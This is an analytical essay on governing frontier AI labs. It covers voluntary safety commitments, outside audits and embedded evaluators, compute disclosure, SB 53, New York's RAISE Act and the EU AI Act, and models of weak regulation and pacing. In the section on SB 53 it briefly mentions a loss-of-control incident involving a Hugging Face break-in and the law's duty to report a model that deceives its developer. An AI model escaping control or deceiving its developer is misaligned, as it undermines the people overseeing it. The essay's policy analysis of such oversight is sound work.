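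High scores also call for caution. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did other things that worked against the commitment. They also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and could choose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. No company got higher than a D+ on preparing for existential risks.

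A company can keep weak promises perfectly and still get a poor grade, so the two sets of scores don't conflict. But the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous levels. All four scored at least 67% on the White House commitments. Companies seem to keep promises to publish and test much better than promises to stop, which fits the idea that they keep promises that require little sacrifice.

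### What each kind of check can reveal

Outsiders have four main ways to learn more about what a lab does.

| Check | What outsiders learn | What still depends on the lab's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk reports | The lab's reasoning and the results it chose to publish | Whether it left out tests or tried hard enough to find dangers |
| Outside review | Whether independent experts accept the reasoning and can repeat the results | Whether reviewers saw the right model and all the relevant records |
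| Embedded evaluators | Whether daily practice matches the written policy | Whether evaluators can look anywhere, publish what they find and keep their access afterwards |
| Verified compute disclosure | How much computing power goes into making models more capable | Whether the lab logged all its computers and described the work correctly |

Risk reports are easy to produce and leave a record that later events can contradict. Outside review adds a second opinion, and more of it may be coming. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord that sets these deadlines is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company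 that misses a deadline breaks a promise that is easy to check, but a company can hire an auditor on time and still give it little access.

Auditors also have to know what to look for. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor may be able to confirm that a lab ran the tests in its framework without knowing whether those tests still detect the danger.

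Embedded evaluators should see much more because they work inside the company. Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have started work. Their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI evaluators working inside labs will restrain anyone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because governments require them. If the evaluators earn far less than the lab's employees, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the lab's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

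To illustrate the incentive he describes, suppose a contract earns an evaluator 10 a year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, its future years are worth 90. If a harsh report has a one in three chance of ending the contract, it costs the evaluator 30 on average. Garages in California's emissions programme had a similar incentive, since drivers tended to return to the ones that had passed their cars.

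But evaluators can be useful without being fearless. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic found the January incident it had missed, so the prospect of outside review improved the company's own search. A lab that wants people to trust its evaluators could give them contracts it can't cancel early, pay them through a fund it doesn't control and let them publish without its permission. Each step would address part of Karpf's objection without requiring a new law.

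Verified compute disclosure would make it easier to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its computers, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would verify the totals. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers.

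The log could settle disputes like the one over whether Anthropic's November delay was just a gap between training runs. If the share of computing devoted to capabilities barely fell, the company had mostly moved its effort to other capabilities work. The disclosures could also help enforce a limit on that share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would postpone an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

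An auditor could check a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If a lab had mislabelled 5% of its jobs, an auditor who inspected 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled job. But a sample from the log can't reveal computers the lab left out of it, so the auditor would also have to compare the log's total with the chips the lab owns or rents.

Labeling research is harder because some of it, such as work on making a model follow instructions, can make a model both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any research that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. But they admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases, each of which a lab under a cap would have good reason to dispute.

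### When the law holds a lab to its own framework

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks. The European Union relies on its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, and on a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
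| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Signatories adopt one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

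SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks and about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

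Without these laws, people who catch a lab ignoring its framework can complain, stop buying its products or resign. Under SB 53, the attorney general can also take the lab to court, without having to show that the breach hurt anyone. The lab can still amend its framework, and the law doesn't require it to warn people in advance. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and explain the change.

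The penalties differ enormously in size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, about every eight minutes. At that rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. A single fine under SB 53 would therefore matter to a large lab mainly because a court had found that it broke the law.

There has been little enforcement to learn from. The EU couldn't impose fines until August 2026, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the duty under California's SB 53 to follow a published framework, but OpenAI disputes this. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, the cover of the Attorney General's complaint cited older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

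Those older laws may fit the case better. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face incident caused neither. It separately requires them to report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The lawsuit also shows that a state can sue over a misleading voluntary promise without a special AI statute.

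*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One of the most important choices is how closely to read labs' frameworks. If officials check only that a lab has published one, the duty to follow it won't mean much.

### Why binding promises may become vaguer

A lab that must keep its promises has a reason to word them vaguely. Suppose a promise to test models every month is worth 5 points more in public trust than a promise to test them "regularly", and the lab has a 10% chance of missing a test by accident. If a missed test does 20 points of harm through embarrassment, the specific promise still leaves the lab 3 points better off on average. If legal trouble raises the harm to 80 points, the specific promise leaves the lab 3 points worse off on average, so it writes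 "regularly".

A lower penalty for self-reported lapses could bring the specific promise back, since it would again be worth making at a cost of 30. Alternatively, the law could set the testing interval, so that no lab could avoid it through careful drafting.

Anthropic has dealt with the problem by keeping two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which may go further than the law or differ from it. So breaching the voluntary policy doesn't automatically violate SB 53's duty to follow a framework, though the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

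This arrangement lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. But someone who reads the more famous document may overestimate what the law can enforce. A lab with two documents should clearly mark which promises appear in both.

The wider evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The laws may well have led companies to write longer documents without making their promises more specific.

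Several labs also weakened their promises to pause around the same time. They may have feared being held to those promises, but Anthropic cited competition and the difficulty of the higher safety levels, and neither reason depends on SB 53. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing how labs reworded the promises that the law covers with how they reworded the ones it doesn't.

### Weak rules and voluntary penalties

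A legal minimum for safety can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer, such as a lab, and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a field such as medicine. Both can invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises, ignoring performance. The developer adds some safety first, then the specialist adds more. Each company earns 10 for every point of safety in the final product and pays n² to add n points.

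| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 9 for the specialist's product | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| 6 for the developer's model | 6 | 5 | 11 | 74 | 85 |
| 6 for the model and 12 for the product | 6 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 84 |

When the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 9, the developer knows the specialist will have to do the safety work, so it does none. Total safety falls from 10 to 9. The rule backfires because it requires less than the companies were already providing together.

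A stricter rule for both companies leaves each better off than no rule. Neither would add the sixth point alone, because it would bear the whole burden and get only part of the benefit. The law lets each rely on the other, much as a binding contract would.

Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire when they apply to the specialist or to both companies, but not when they apply only to the developer. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all place duties on developers, so they mostly avoid this problem. The risk would be greater if lawmakers regulated only the hospitals and banks that use developers' models. Laufer and colleagues also assume that safer products earn more, which is doubtful for safety against catastrophes that mainly hurt other people.

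In a 2022 paper on voluntary safety commitments, Han and colleagues modeled an AI race in which companies could agree in advance to be penalized for breaking a safety agreement. In their model, punishing every company that takes risks can do harm, because society would sometimes benefit from faster progress. Results were better when companies could choose whether to join the agreement and only those that joined and then broke it were penalized.

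Suppose two labs each earn 4 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 6. Without an agreement, both are careless. Now suppose they can sign an agreement to be careful, which takes effect only if both join and carries a penalty of 5 for breaking it. Cheating would earn a lab 6 − 5 = 1, so both sign and both earn 4.

If the technology were fairly safe and two labs would each earn 5 by moving fast, neither would sign. A penalty of 5 on every fast-moving lab could instead leave each with only 4. Under the voluntary version, a regulator doesn't need to know how safe the technology is, because the labs' decision to sign already depends on it.

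That flexibility works only if what is good for the labs is also good for everyone else. If speed were profitable for labs but dangerous for the public, they would also refuse to sign, and a government couldn't rely on volunteers. Still, the model suggests that adding a penalty for breaking the White House accord would be an easy improvement, since the accord already has signatories.

### Requests for limits that apply to everyone

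Many people inside the labs want outside help to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

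The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, which is partly why so many could agree. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The statement is good evidence that senior staff see the race as a shared problem, but much weaker evidence that any of their companies would accept a burdensome limit, because signing it committed them to nothing.

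The companies' own statements have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They did not say what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Amodei has since been more specific about what the law should require. In June he called for binding rules, like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, that would let the government block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

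Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also argues that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and strongly agrees with both points. They are evidence against the charge that Amodei only wants rules that suit Anthropic, because a company writing a law for itself would probably ask for protection from lawsuits and from fifty sets of state rules.

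Karpf objects that the industry shouldn't set its own pace at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. In his view, each proposal benefits Anthropic, partly because rivals would have to adopt practices it already has. He also thinks the company could revise any proposal that got in its way. He would rather existing regulators act, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive.

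Karpf wrote in September, before Amodei outlined his ideas for legislation. A law would meet part of Karpf's objection because Anthropic couldn't revise it alone. Karpf's point about bank supervisors also supports Amodei's request, since it implies that embedded evaluators need the force of law. But the objection remains strong on the details, because if the companies that know most about the technology also write the tests, they may choose ones that they can pass and their competitors can't.

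Proposals now before Congress would take some of those decisions away from the labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before releasing any advanced model, so a lab would have to persuade someone else that its model was safe instead of judging for itself whether it had kept its promise.
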